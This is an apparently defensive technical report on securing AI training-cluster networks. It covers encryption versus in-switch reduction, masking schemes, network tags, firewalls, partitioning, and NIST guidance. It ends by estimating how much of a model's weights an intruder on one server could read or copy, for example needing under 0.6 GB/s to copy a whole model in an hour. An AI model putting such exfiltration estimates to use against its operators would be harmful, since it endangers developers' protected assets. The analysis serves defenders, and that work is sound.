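| All-reduce | 0.056 ms | 0.097 ms | 0.109 ms |
| All-to-all | 0.049 ms (nothing to add) | 0.049 ms | 0.055 ms |

The all-reduce takes almost twice as long in confidential mode, and most of the increase comes from losing in-switch addition rather than from encryption itself. The all-to-all takes only 12% longer.

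In a twelve-layer dense model with tensor parallelism, the 48 all-reduces for each small batch would take 2.6 ms longer in total, including 0.6 ms for encryption. If the forward pass takes 3 ms per layer and the backward pass twice as long, the delay adds 2.4% to the 108 ms of computation. Twelve mixture-of-experts layers need 48 all-to-alls, which would take only 0.3 ms longer. Mixture-of-experts models are still affected by slower all-reduces, because they use them for gradients and sometimes for tensor parallelism in the layers between the experts.

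Published tests may miss much of this difference. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, confidential mode made an all-reduce among four GPUs take 1.19 times as long and an all-to-all 1.15 times as long. If the switch had done the additions in the unencrypted test and bandwidth had been the only limit, the all-reduce factor should have been about 1.7. Either the GPUs did the additions in both tests, or something other than the links limited the speed. The second is plausible because the unencrypted all-reduce reached only 185 GB/s, about a fifth of what each link can carry in one direction.

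The inference results may also leave out the slowdown from losing in-switch reduction. Asad and Grunseid report that their main multi-GPU tests used the same all-reduce method with and without confidential mode. In its own tests, NVIDIA left symmetric memory, an option for faster collectives, off in the baseline. A developer who already relies on in-switch reduction could therefore lose more performance by turning on Blackwell's confidential mode than these results suggest.

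Verma and Drean say the missing feature is one reason confidential mode slows Blackwell more than Hopper. Their training results don't clearly show a larger slowdown on Blackwell. It lost slightly more throughput than Hopper in full fine-tuning but slightly less in LoRA, and the two systems trained different models.

### Letting the switch read the data

*Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with In-Network Aggregation* (2019) describes a system for adding gradients in a programmable switch and discusses its conflict with encryption in an appendix. It first suggests that the speedup is large enough that developers "might simply forego encryption for ML training traffic". That only makes sense if they trust everyone who can reach the cables and switches.

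A second option is to encrypt each cable separately, as MACsec does. The switch would decrypt the blocks, add them, and encrypt the total for each GPU. With eight GPUs, each would still send 256 MB instead of 448 MB, but a hostile switch could read the gradients. According to the 2019 paper, the extra hardware would also likely be expensive.

Chrapek and colleagues see further problems with giving switches access to encrypted data. If the GPUs use end-to-end keys, every switch that might do the adding needs a copy, because dynamic routing makes it impossible to know in advance which ones will. Using separate keys for each cable avoids this, but decryption and encryption still add delay at every switch. Running the additions in a protected area inside the switch would let customers verify its software, but entering and leaving that area takes time, which makes it hard for the switch to keep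 up with the link.

### Masks that cancel out

Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted data. With the Paillier cipher, for example, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encrypted sum of the originals. But Chrapek and colleagues report that Paillier at least doubles the size of the data. In-switch reduction would then need at least 512 MB per GPU, more than the 448 MB that each GPU sends in a ring of eight.

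The HEAR system hides each number by adding a random mask. Suppose all numbers run from 0 to 15 and then start again at 0, like the hours on a clock. GPU A has the number 5 and the mask 1, so it sends 6. GPU B has the number 8 and the mask 7, so it sends 15. The switch adds 6 and 15 to get 21, which becomes 5 on this clock. Both GPUs know that the masks add up to 8, so they subtract 8 from 5 and get −3, which is 13 on the clock, the correct sum of 5 and 8.

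With 1,000 GPUs, each would have to generate and subtract 1,000 masks. HEAR avoids this by having every GPU except the last also subtract the next GPU's mask:

- GPU A sends 5 + 1 − 7 = −1, which becomes 15.
- GPU B, the last in line, sends 8 + 7 = 15.
- The switch adds them to get 30, which becomes 14.
- B's mask has canceled out, so both GPUs subtract only A's mask and get 13.

The switch receives 15 from both GPUs, although their numbers differ. Without the masks, it can't determine which of the 16 possible numbers either 15 stands for. This works only if nobody can predict the masks and the GPUs never reuse them. HEAR uses AES to generate new masks for every position in the block and every all-reduce. Each participant stores six keys, no matter how many others there are.

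Chrapek and colleagues tested HEAR on Piz Daint, a Swiss supercomputer with a 100 Gb/s network, using up to 1,152 CPU processes. HEAR reached about 80% of the normal all-reduce throughput with 16 MB blocks. Its peak throughput was 9.5 GB/s, compared with 11.1 GB/s without it. In simulated training, a step took 31% longer for the image model ResNet-152, whose only communication is all-reduces, and 3–17% longer for three other models, including GPT-3.

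No switch added numbers in these tests, so they show how much the masks reduce throughput but not the benefit of combining them with in-switch reduction. If HEAR kept 80% of the throughput with in-switch reduction, an all-reduce among eight GPUs would be 1.4 times as fast as an unencrypted ring. Generating the masks fast enough would be difficult, though. The best version of the code masked 9 GB/s per processor core, so a Blackwell GPU sending 900 GB/s over NVLink would need 100 cores. At that speed, circuits in the GPU would have to do the masking.

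### Decimals and tampering

The clock method works for integers, with no loss of accuracy and no change to the switch. But training normally uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so adding a large mask to a small gradient would lose the gradient to rounding.

For these numbers, HEAR multiplies instead of adding. In an example from Chrapek and colleagues, two participants multiply their values, 224 and 640, by the secret factor 12,288. The switch adds the products, and dividing the total by 12,288 gives the correct sum, 864. Both participants must use the same factor to recover the sum.

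The shared factor weakens the protection. A switch that divides the first product by the second gets 0.35, which is also 224 divided by 640. This reveals the ratio of the two gradients but not the gradients themselves. A variant with separate factors avoids this but is slower and less precise. Both versions need switches with a new kind of floating-point arithmetic, in which exponents wrap around like the numbers on a clock. Without extra bits per number, rounding errors in the main version grow almost tenfold.

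Developers could instead multiply gradients by an agreed scale and round them to integers, which the switch in the 2019 paper already adds. But gradients often take up two bytes each, and two-byte integers cover a much narrower range than two-byte floating-point numbers. With four-byte integers, each GPU would send 512 MB, again more than in a ring of eight.

HEAR also can't detect tampering by itself. If a hostile switch changed the total in the clock example from 14 to 15, both GPUs would calculate 14 instead of 13 and notice nothing. Chrapek and colleagues describe a tag that survives addition. For each encrypted number c, a GPU calculates

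tag = (s − c) ÷ Z,

where s is a fresh secret number, Z is a secret key, and the division follows the rules of clock arithmetic with a prime number of hours. The switch adds the tags as well as the encrypted numbers. The GPUs then check that the sum of all the s values equals the total of c plus Z times the total of the tags.

With a 64-bit prime, these tags can more than triple the amount of data, and Chrapek and colleagues know of no equivalent for floating-point numbers. With eight GPUs, tripling the data brings it to 768 MB per GPU, compared with 448 MB plus small AES-GCM tags in an encrypted ring. Developers who need protection against both eavesdropping and tampering are therefore better off letting the GPUs add the numbers.

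## What do segmentation and inline checks cost?

Segmentation and inline checks only determine whether a packet may pass. They don't change its data. How much they slow training depends mainly on how much work the hardware does per packet, which ranges from comparing two numbers to reading the packet's entire contents.

| Measure | What the hardware looks up | When | What happens when its table or memory is full |
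|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | A group number in the header | Every packet | New jobs can't start |
| Rule table | Addresses, ports and protocol | Every packet | Packets take a detour through slower memory or software |
| Connection tracking | The record of an existing connection | Every packet, with extra work for the first | New connections fail |
| Content inspection | Patterns in the data | Every packet, sometimes several together | Packets wait, disappear or pass unchecked |

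### Tags compared in hardware

A tag is a number in the packet header that identifies a group of machines. Network cards and switches compare it with a list of permitted groups, which takes the same small amount of work for every packet.

InfiniBand's tags are 16-bit partition keys. Fifteen bits hold the partition number, and the remaining bit marks a machine as a full or limited member. Limited members can exchange data with full members but not with one another, so several jobs can share a storage server without reaching each other. A central program called the subnet manager gives each card its list of keys, and the receiving card drops any packet whose key doesn't match. According to Wang and colleagues, access to these keys is one of the few parts of RDMA that an administrator can control through the standard Linux kernel.

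Ethernet's older VLAN standard allows only 4,096 tags. VXLAN allows about 16 million, as Inam, Bhavsar and colleagues (2026) explain in *ScaleAcross*. VXLAN wraps each packet in a second one that carries the tag, which adds 50 bytes, or 1.2% of a 4,096-byte payload. Alibaba Cloud reports that VXLAN adds 1 µs of delay and reduces throughput by 1% in training on 1,000 GPUs. If the 1% refers to network throughput, the extra bytes explain the whole loss, and a training step with 20% exposed communication would take about 0.2% longer. Alibaba's figures come from slides that promote an alternative to VXLAN, so the company had no reason to understate them.

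Researchers have tested tags most directly on Slingshot, a supercomputer network made by HPE. Friese, Eleliemy and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap*, describe how its tags work:

1. A program asks the network card for an endpoint and names the virtual network it wants to use.
2. The card's driver checks whether the program has permission to use that network.
3. The card puts the network's number on every packet the program sends.
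4. The switch forwards a packet only if both the sending and the receiving card have access to that network.
5. The receiving card delivers the packet only if the number matches the endpoint.

The first two steps happen once per endpoint. After that, only hardware is involved.

Friese and colleagues gave each job its own network number under Kubernetes, a system that starts and manages programs in containers (isolated software packages that share one machine). Throughput and delay between two servers stayed within 1% of their values when all jobs shared one number, which is no more than the usual variation between runs. Separate numbers therefore caused no measurable slowdown compared with a shared one, but the test doesn't show the effect of network numbers themselves because the comparison runs used one too.

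In *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services*, Watson, Kawafi and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer. Small messages took 3.11 µs with or without separate networks, and 2.22 µs outside Kubernetes. The container software therefore added 0.89 µs, while separating the networks added no measurable delay. For large messages, bandwidth reached the network's full 200 Gb/s in every setup. The researchers also gave a third container the network number and access details of two others, but it still failed to open an endpoint.

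Both studies have co-authors at HPE, which sells Slingshot, and both measured transfers between two servers rather than collectives. But the result makes sense because the switch performs the comparison anyway, and it held at two sites with different processors.

The overhead appears when jobs start. In Friese and colleagues' tests, the typical time to start and remove a job rose by 3.5% when jobs arrived gradually and 1.6% when 500 arrived at once. The system also waits 30 seconds before it reuses a network number, so that a leftover process from an old job can't end up in a new job's network. If no number is free, the container doesn't start. Watson and colleagues ran out of numbers because finished jobs kept theirs until someone deleted the jobs' records. They fixed this by automating the deletion. Each isolated container also takes up one of only three resource pools on a network card,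 and this limit is harder to avoid.

The Ultra Ethernet standard uses jobs to restrict which endpoints can communicate. Bennett and Patel (2025), in *The New AI Networks*, explain that each endpoint belongs to one job and can exchange data only with endpoints that have the same job identifier. A network card can host several endpoints, so it can serve more than one job. A trusted service creates the jobs and assigns the endpoints. Comparing job identifiers resembles Slingshot's check, so it should add about as little overhead.

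A tag protects a job only if attackers can't write the tag themselves. An intruder who controls a network card could put any tag in a packet, unless the switch checks which tags that card may use. Ultra Ethernet's optional encryption makes forging a tag harder because it also authenticates the IP addresses, as *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* explains.

### Checks when a connection opens

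A check at connection set-up adds no work to the packets that follow. Wang and colleagues timed this kind of check on ordinary 100 Gb/s network cards with their MTRDMA system, which limits how many queue pairs and memory regions each tenant can create. Opening a queue pair took 240 µs on average without MTRDMA and 276 µs with it. The check itself took about 0.13 µs, and the averages varied by 24–29 µs between runs, so the true increase may be well below 36 µs. Once the connection was open, bandwidth stayed within 1% of normal and delay within about 3%.

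Even the full 36 µs per queue pair would add little time to a long run. In an all-to-all among 1,024 GPUs with one network card each, every card needs at least 1,023 queue pairs, so opening them one after another would take about 37 ms longer. This delay occurs when the job starts and after each restart.

The limits stop a neighbor from filling the card's internal memory. When a neighbor tried to open 100 queue pairs, another tenant's throughput stayed at 91.45 Gb/s with MTRDMA but fell to 5.0 Gb/s without it. Under either of two systems that divide bandwidth between existing connections, the tenant still lost 87–88% of its throughput. The Linux kernel also has a cap, but it counts all kinds of RDMA objects together. A cap of 20 objects contained the attack, though the remaining connections took about 30% of the tenant's bandwidth. The same cap would also have blocked an ordinary database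 program, which needed 1,000 memory regions.

A training job can fill the card's memory even without an attacker. *Communication-Semantic-Aware RDMA Loss Recovery for QP-scalable Hyperscale AI Training* (2026) reports that a card can hold only a few thousand queue pairs and must fetch the rest from the server's memory. If a job opens four queue pairs per partner, an all-to-all among 1,024 GPUs needs 4,092 on each card. Wang and colleagues put the safe limit for their older cards at 50–100 per port. A limit of 100 would protect other jobs on the card, but it would prevent an all-to-all with direct connections between every pair from using more than 101 GPUs. Quotas therefore suit small jobs that share a card, while a large run does better with its own cards.

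Google Cloud has firewall rules for RDMA networks, but they are much more limited than its ordinary ones. According to Google Cloud's *RDMA network profiles*, these networks allow all incoming and outgoing traffic unless the customer adds rules. Its *Create and manage firewall rules for RoCE VPC networks* states that the rules can filter only incoming traffic. Google Cloud also notes that they work for virtual machines but not for bare-metal servers, which customers rent without virtualization.

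An operator learns little from such a check. Google Cloud's firewall logs an allowed connection once, when it opens, and records only the two IP addresses. If an intruder took over that connection an hour later, the log would contain nothing new. The firewall logs refused attempts for as long as they continue, at most once every five seconds, and includes the ports and protocol.

### Rule tables in switches and network cards

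A rule table assigns an action to each listed combination of addresses, ports and protocols. Rules can apply to a single pair of machines, which allows finer control than tags but fills the table quickly. A central device that controls an all-to-all among 4,096 GPUs needs a rule for each direction of each pair, or almost 17 million rules. Each network card needs only 4,095 rules, one per partner, if it checks just its own incoming traffic.

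A DPU (data processing unit) is a network card with its own processors, and NVIDIA's BlueField-3 is a common example. According to *Towards Simple Models of Complex SmartNICs* (2026), the BlueField-3's built-in switch can hold up to 8 million rules and match packets against them at 400 Gb/s. But the switch can perform only a few kinds of operation, so more complex checks need the card's 16 Arm processor cores, which sit off the main path. *TurboRetry* (2026) reports that traffic has to cross an internal PCIe switch to reach those cores, which adds delay.

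An independent test also found a limit on the fast path. *XenoFlow* (2025) describes a DNS load balancer built on the BlueField-3's hardware rules. The card handled at most 96.7 million small packets per second and dropped the rest. A 400 Gb/s link carries only about 12 million packets per second if each holds 4,096 bytes of data, so the limit should not affect large collectives. It would matter for packets smaller than about 500 bytes.

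Link speed is the greater obstacle. Each Rubin GPU has two 800 Gb/s ports for traffic to GPUs in other racks, so filtering that traffic would take four BlueField-3 cards per GPU.

ByteDance's cloud gateways connect virtual machines with one another, with other regions and with customers' own data centers. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Gryphon* that the gateways' switches were running out of table space, with the busiest part of the chip using 97% of its memory. They added four DPUs to each gateway and moved the largest tables there. The main address table grew from 1 million to 10 million entries, and the access table could hold 1,000 times as many rules. The gateway still carried 1.6 Tb/s, but average delay rose by about 8 µs. It also cost about three times as much as the switch-only version and used twice the power.

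If a DPU has no entry in its table for a packet, its processor cores work out where to send it and store the result for later packets. This software path took about 40 µs on average, 14 µs longer than a successful lookup, and more than 60 µs for the slowest packet in a thousand. Over 99.9% of ByteDance's traffic did not need it. In a training run, most misses would occur at the start, when every connection is new. They would continue throughout the run only if the table was too small and new entries kept replacing old ones.

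The next table shows how much time such delays would add to two examples from earlier sections: a model that runs 240 all-to-alls per pass, and a single ring all-reduce among 1,024 GPUs. It assumes that the delay occurs once in each all-to-all and once in each of the ring's 2,046 rounds, and that no computation overlaps with it.

| Source of delay | Extra time per message | 240 all-to-alls | One ring all-reduce |
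|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Slingshot networks | None measurable | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| Container software on Isambard-AI | 0.89 µs | 0.2 ms | 1.8 ms |
| VXLAN | 1 µs | 0.2 ms | 2 ms |
| Lookup in a gateway's DPU | 8 µs | 1.9 ms | 16 ms |
| Gateway's software path, every time | About 22 µs | 5 ms | 45 ms |

In a one-second pass, a DPU lookup would lengthen the all-to-alls by only 0.2% of the pass time. It would slow the ring much more, which is a reason to use trees for the largest groups if packets must pass through such a device. These figures are rough because ByteDance's gateways carry cloud traffic, not collectives.

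How a rule works can affect performance more than where it is stored. Xu and colleagues first tried to match address ranges on the DPU, which took several consecutive memory lookups per packet. Performance dropped so much that they moved these rules back to the switch chip. Logging each connection, by contrast, added less than 0.1 µs.

Companies that sell security software for DPUs often promise that it has no impact on AI performance. NVIDIA's cluster designs typically put DPUs on the frontend network, which handles traffic entering the cluster, and use simpler network cards between the GPUs. The promise can therefore be true of the frontend even if filtering traffic between GPUs would reduce performance.

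### Firewalls that track connections

A connection-tracking firewall checks the first packet of a connection against its rules and then creates a record. For later packets, it looks up the record, checks that the packet fits the connection's current state and updates the record. This lets it reject a reply that nobody requested, which a plain rule table can't do. When the table of records is full, the firewall can't admit new connections. Linux, for example, drops their packets.

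Eli Dart and colleagues at ESnet, the network that links US national laboratories, made the classic case against such firewalls in 2013. They argued that many firewalls divide connections among several fairly slow processors. This works well for an office with thousands of small connections, but a large scientific transfer is one connection that sends bursts at the full speed of the link. The single processor assigned to it can't keep up, so its buffer overflows and packets are lost. Their alternative, the Science DMZ, puts the transfer servers in a separate part of the network and protects them with rule tables in the router.

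Losing packets is so harmful because TCP, the usual internet protocol, slows down after each loss. A standard approximation for its speed is

speed = packet size ÷ (round-trip time × √loss rate).

A TCP transfer between distant laboratories reaches only 144 Mb/s, even on a 10 Gb/s link, if it uses 9,000-byte packets, has a 50 ms round trip and loses one packet in 10,000. With a 10 µs round trip inside a data center, the same formula gives 720 Gb/s, so this part of the argument doesn't apply to a training cluster, even if it used TCP.

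The problem with bursts does apply, because collectives consist of a few very large flows that all start at once. When a packet is lost, many RDMA cards resend that packet and everything after it. *Communication-Semantic-Aware RDMA Loss Recovery for QP-scalable Hyperscale AI Training* warns that a few lost packets can delay a whole training iteration.

RDMA traffic is also hard to track. Firewalls usually recognize a connection by its two addresses, two ports and protocol. RDMA over Ethernet always uses the same destination port, so only the source port distinguishes several queue pairs between the same two cards. Inam and colleagues cite reports from production clusters in which different queue pairs received the same source port. A firewall would treat these queue pairs as one connection unless it also read the RDMA header.

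A tracking firewall also needs to see every packet of a connection, while the newest AI networks deliberately spread a connection's packets over many paths. Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA Spectrum-X*, tested both approaches on 64 servers with 400 Gb/s cards. When each connection kept to one path, half of the GPU pairs got less than about 300 Gb/s, and some fell to 25 Gb/s because several connections shared a path. When the switches chose a path for each packet, 99% of the pairs got at least 377 Gb/s. A firewall in the middle of the network would either see fragments of each connection or force the traffic back onto fixed paths. (The two setups also used different methods of congestion control, so fixed paths may not account for the whole difference.)

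A firewall in the receiving network card avoids this problem, because all the packets arrive there. It still has to keep up with the card's full speed and have memory for every connection.

### Inspecting the contents

Content inspection compares the data with known patterns, such as parts of malware or confidential documents. It takes by far the most work per packet. At 1,600 Gb/s, a packet with 4,096 bytes of data arrives about every 21 ns. A processor core running at 3 GHz completes about 63 clock cycles in that time, far too few to read the whole packet. The operator would need many cores or specialized circuits working in parallel.

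Current hardware falls well short of this speed. Heer and colleagues' packet inspector, for example, ran on a 100 Gb/s card. *TurboRetry* found that one Arm core on the BlueField-3 could start about 4 million operations per second on the card's encryption circuit. At that rate, just handing every full-size packet on a 400 Gb/s link to a circuit would fully occupy three cores. Even the software path in ByteDance's gateways reads only packet headers, which Xu and colleagues give as one reason it doesn't become a bottleneck.

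It is also unclear what an inspector should look for in traffic between GPUs. Gradients and activations are long blocks of numbers with no fixed pattern, and stolen model weights would look much the same. If the GPUs or network cards encrypt the traffic, an inspector between them can't read it. Inspection is more promising on the frontend network, where traffic is slower and files have recognizable formats.

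*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing widely used security standards with the design of data centers that train AI models for a single owner. It found that the standards rely on inspection and enforcement points that "simply don't exist in accelerator fabrics", the networks between AI chips. Most traffic in a training cluster flows between machines inside it, while the usual defenses concentrate on traffic going in and out. The report adds that ordinary monitoring may not be feasible at the speeds of these networks.

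That finding fits content inspection and NVLink, where no network card sits between the GPUs. It is too broad for the scale-out network, where Slingshot's switches enforce tags on every packet without measurable delay and InfiniBand's cards check partition keys. These networks can refuse packets, but they have no place to examine the data inside them.

The foundation recommends starting from the strictest set of controls published by NIST, the US standards agency, and recording where the network between the chips needs substitute controls. It also recommends that operators isolate the management network and give it the highest level of protection, since an intruder there could spread across the whole cluster. Stricter checks on the management network shouldn't slow the collectives.

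### A blocked neighbor can still slow the run

Tags and rules control which machines can exchange data, but not how much of a shared link each job uses. Two jobs with different tags may be unable to reach each other but still send packets through the same switches and cables.

Khashab and colleagues measured the effect with two all-to-alls running at the same time, one on 16 servers and the other on 48. On ordinary Ethernet, the smaller group's bandwidth fell to 10.9 GB/s, which they describe as a drop of about 80%. Compared with the 43 GB/s that Ethernet reached with a single all-to-all, it is a drop of 75%. On Spectrum-X, NVIDIA's Ethernet system for AI clusters, they report almost no loss. (The paper lists this test under a cluster of 36 servers, although the two groups add up to 64, so the exact setup is unclear.)

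They also trained a reduced version of DeepSeek-V3 on 16 servers while 16 others sent heavy RDMA traffic across the same network.

| Network | Training step alone | With background traffic | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Ethernet | 735 ms | 1,180 ms | 61% |
| Spectrum-X | 667 ms | 668 ms | 0.1% |

The neighbor's traffic added 445 ms to each step on ordinary Ethernet, while a DPU lookup for each of 240 all-to-alls would add about 2 ms in total. If training slows down after an operator adds tags to a crowded network, congestion is therefore a more likely cause than the tags.

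NVIDIA sells Spectrum-X and ran these tests itself. The "ordinary Ethernet" in the tests used fixed paths and an older congestion control method, so another supplier's network could perform better. The background traffic was also close to a worst case. The tests show how badly a neighbor can slow a run when the network manages congestion poorly, but they don't show that only NVIDIA's product prevents this slowdown.

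Spectrum-X has to react very quickly to changes in traffic. Its switches send each packet through one of the least busy ports, and the network cards slow down when the receiving end is congested. In a simulation by Khashab and colleagues, queues stayed short if the switch's information about its ports was 0.1 µs old. They grew almost fivefold at 1 µs, and at 2.5 µs the choice of port was practically random. Hardware in the switch can react in time, but software on a DPU's processor cores would be too slow.

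A job also competes for bandwidth with neighbors that behave correctly. Wang and colleagues combined their connection limits with software that shares bandwidth fairly, and tested the combination against two neighbors, one that overloaded the card's memory and one that overloaded the link. The victim's throughput rose from 4.2 to 45.7 Gb/s, which was still half of the 91.5 Gb/s it had alone, because three tenants were sharing a 100 Gb/s link. Restoring the rest would have required more capacity or fewer neighbors.

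### GPUs left idle by fixed partitions

Operators can avoid congestion and contact between groups by giving each group its own servers and switches. Packets then need no extra checks, but other groups can't use a group's idle GPUs. On Isambard-AI, Watson and colleagues reserved a set of servers for their isolated cluster, so the main scheduler could no longer place ordinary jobs on them.

Suppose a cluster has 4,096 GPUs and four teams. With fixed partitions, each team has 1,024 GPUs, whatever it needs that week.

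| Team | GPUs it needs | In use with fixed partitions | In use with a shared pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| B | 768 | 768 | 768 |
| C | 512 | 512 | 512 |
| D | 1,536 | 1,024 | 1,536 |
| Idle GPUs | | 768 | 256 |

The partitions leave 512 more GPUs idle than the shared pool does, or 12.5% of the cluster. If team D's model doesn't fit on 1,024 GPUs, its job can't run and 1,792 GPUs are idle, or 44% of the cluster. By comparison, a 1% throughput loss from VXLAN would be equivalent to losing 41 GPUs.

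GPUs also sit idle when the partition size isn't a multiple of the job size. If every job needs 384 GPUs, only two jobs fit in each partition, so the four partitions can run eight jobs at once, compared with ten in the shared pool.

Spare servers, which long runs need to replace machines that fail, add to the difference. Suppose each of four partitions has 128 servers with eight GPUs each, and on average one server per partition is broken at any time. If failures are independent, each partition needs four spares to have enough 99% of the time, or 16 in total. A pool shared across the cluster needs only nine. Partitioning therefore requires seven more spare servers, or 56 GPUs.

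These losses come from keeping the boundaries fixed. With tags, an operator can move servers to another group between jobs by changing a setting. The servers still need some preparation, such as clearing their memory and checking their firmware, but even an hour of this per server every week would take only 0.6% of the cluster's time. Partitions with separate switches and cables are much harder to change, so they make most sense for groups whose needs stay the same for months.

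## Is a boundary around each job enough?

Tags can keep jobs apart at almost no cost in throughput, and operators can redraw the boundaries whenever a new job starts. It is tempting to stop there and leave the traffic inside each job unchecked and unencrypted. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The machines in a job have to exchange data, so the network must let them.
2. They run the same program for the same owner, so they have no reason to distrust one another.
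3. A machine that an attacker takes over already holds whatever an inner check would guard.
4. Inner checks and encryption slow the collectives.

If all four are true, security controls belong at the edge of the job and not inside it.

### Who relies on this argument

Common training software is designed to run inside a job boundary. The security policy of PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, describes its features for distributed computing as "intended for internal communication only". For performance reasons, these features send messages unencrypted and don't verify who is connecting. They also run any workload they receive "without performing any checks". Anyone who can reach the network can therefore run code with the same rights as the user who started the training program.

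Ray is a system for running programs across many machines. Its *Security* documentation likewise states that "security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster" and that encrypting traffic does not replace network isolation. A Ray cluster can run several jobs at once but does not isolate them from each other, so users who need isolation should give each workload its own cluster. Version 2.52 added an optional check of access tokens, which the documentation describes as an extra layer of defense. Google Cloud warns that without such a check, anyone who can get a request to the cluster's head machine can run arbitrary code.

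NVIDIA's Kubernetes driver can put a boundary around a job on NVLink. It creates "ComputeDomains", groups of pods that can reach one another over NVLink across several servers, where a pod is one or more containers that Kubernetes starts together. NVIDIA guarantees "secure isolation" from pods that are both outside the domain and in a different namespace (a named section of a Kubernetes cluster), so two jobs in the same namespace don't get that guarantee. According to Kubernetes' *ComputeDomain workloads*, workloads also share a single NVLink memory channel if the operator chooses to manage the underlying service on the host. The boundary can be as large as a rack, as in an example from CoreWeave, a cloud company, of a job that fills all 18 servers of a 72-GPU rack.

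Network standards partly support relying on a boundary around each job. Xia and colleagues write that "all entities participating in a job may belong to the same trust domain", which lets them share root keys. Ultra Ethernet likewise doesn't cryptographically protect members of a secure domain from one another. But both designs encrypt the traffic, so a job's members have to trust one another but don't have to trust the cables and switches between them.

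None of these sources makes the whole argument. The PyTorch and Ray sources describe what the software doesn't protect against, but they don't claim that protection inside the boundary would be useless. The premise that needs testing is that a compromised machine already holds everything worth guarding, because without it the argument is only about cost.

### What NIST recommends inside the computing zone

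NIST has written three guides that bear on this question. The newest is a draft from July 2026, SP 800-239. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, divide an AI data center into four zones:

| Zone | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Access | Connections to outside networks, logins and requests to AI models |
| Management | Job schedulers, monitoring and configuration |
| Data storage | Training data and saved models |
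| Computing | The AI chips, with their scale-up links and scale-out network |

The zones come from NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security* (SP 800-223, 2024), which covers supercomputers. It highly recommends separate physical networks for management, users and high-speed traffic. These networks separate the zones from one another but do not divide the computing zone itself. The guide mentions that a virtualized system can divide it by putting each multi-server job in its own isolated compute zone. It also describes two dangers that a boundary around each job does not remove. Direct memory access between servers may bypass the operating system kernel's protections, and administrator rights on one server may, depending on the configuration, amount to administrator rights on all of them.

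NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025), the draft of SP 800-234, comes closest to endorsing the job boundary. It lets users reach only the servers the scheduler has assigned to them. Connections between a job's processes on different servers "can be classified as authorized internal connections". Encrypting internal traffic "may not be practical at this time", so operators may use private networks instead. NIST expects encryption to become more feasible as hardware improves. The draft also gives the computing zone and data storage the lowest priority for logging, and warns that asking users to log in again would disrupt running jobs.

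Guo, Licata and colleagues published the final version of the overlay in May 2026. It builds on NIST's moderate set of security controls, which suits a wide range of supercomputers. A training run that a foreign intelligence service wants to steal from needs stronger protection, so the overlay is weak support for relying only on a boundary around such a run.

In their July 2026 draft, Guo and Tomlinson instead recommend zero trust, an approach that assumes attackers will get in and therefore trusts no user, device or program by default. They think firewalls and similar measures are often inadequate against insiders and stolen credentials. They also suggest monitoring how processes communicate inside the data center.

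But their recommendations include no rule for dividing the computing zone, and they don't explain how to apply zero trust to a collective. Zero trust could mean approving every message, in which case a ring all-reduce among 1,024 GPUs has to wait for 2,046 checks in a row. It could also mean approving only new connections, which would delay the job only when it starts.

### How much of the model can one server read?

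Suppose an intruder controls one eight-GPU server in a training run for a trillion-parameter model. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 2 TB. The way the developers divide the model determines how much of that the intruder can read.

With plain data parallelism, every GPU holds all the weights. Current GPUs can hold all the weights of a small model, but none has enough memory for a trillion-parameter model.

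The intruder could copy the whole model from one server even with sharded data parallelism. With 1,024 GPUs, the server permanently stores only 8/1,024 of the weights, or about 16 GB, but each GPU collects the rest just before use, so the whole model passes through the server during each step. The intruder could copy different layers in different steps, and would need less than 0.6 GB/s to finish in an hour. The pieces would come from slightly different versions of the model, but they would probably still fit together well enough to be useful.

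With tensor or pipeline parallelism, the weights stay where they are and the activations move. If one copy of the model is spread evenly over m GPUs, the server holds

8/m

of it. Developers often keep all the slices of a layer in one server. In that case, tensor parallelism limits what a single GPU holds, but the server still has complete layers. The split between servers comes from the pipeline. With eight slices per layer and 16 pipeline stages, m is 128 and the server holds a sixteenth of the model.

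Expert parallelism spreads the experts over m GPUs, but each GPU usually also has a copy of the parts that all tokens use. If the experts make up a share s of the parameters, the server holds

(1 − s) + s × 8/m.

With 64 GPUs and 95% of the parameters in the experts, that comes to 5% + 11.9%, or about 17%. With 256 GPUs, it falls to 8%.

| How developers divide the model | Stored on the server | Readable during one step |
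|---|---|---|
| Plain data parallelism (if it fitted) | 100% | 100% |
| Sharded data parallelism, 1,024 GPUs | 0.8% (16 GB) | 100% (2 TB) |
| Tensor parallelism within one server, 16 pipeline stages | 6.3% (125 GB) | 6.3% |
| Tensor parallelism over 64 GPUs | 12.5% (250 GB) | 12.5% |
| Expert parallelism over 64 GPUs | 17% (338 GB) | 17% |

For the weights, the premise holds with data parallelism but fails with the other methods, because a sixteenth of a model's layers or an eighth of its experts is not a working model. Other secrets are less well divided among the servers. Every server needs the training program, so an intruder on any of them can copy the developer's methods. Each server also receives tokens or activations from its partners, and these contain traces of the training text.

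Storage can undo the advantage of splitting the model. Training runs regularly save checkpoints, which the Foundation for American Innovation describes as a way to recover from failures and "a portable copy of the model". According to NIST's 2024 guide, most supercomputer file systems leave access control to the operating systems of the machines that use them. An intruder with administrator rights on one of those machines could then read the whole checkpoint, however the model is split. Storage servers that enforce their own rules can prevent this by giving each training server access only to its own part. These checks don't slow the collectives because they happen outside them.

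### How far can the intruder spread?

The figures in the table are for an intruder who stays on one server. PyTorch's policy suggests that spreading to the others would be easy, since a program on one server can send them work and they will run it. The intruder could collect the whole model from sixteen servers, one for each pipeline stage. This makes the job-boundary argument partly circular, since a compromised server can reach everything because no controls inside the boundary stop it.

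Segments inside the job could make spreading harder, because the machines in a large job don't all need to exchange data with one another. Take a job on 4,096 GPUs, or 512 servers, with eight slices per layer, 16 pipeline stages and 32 copies of the model. A server in the middle of the pipeline has the following partners:

- 31 servers with the same layers in other copies, for the gradient all-reduce
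- 2 servers with the neighboring layers, for activations

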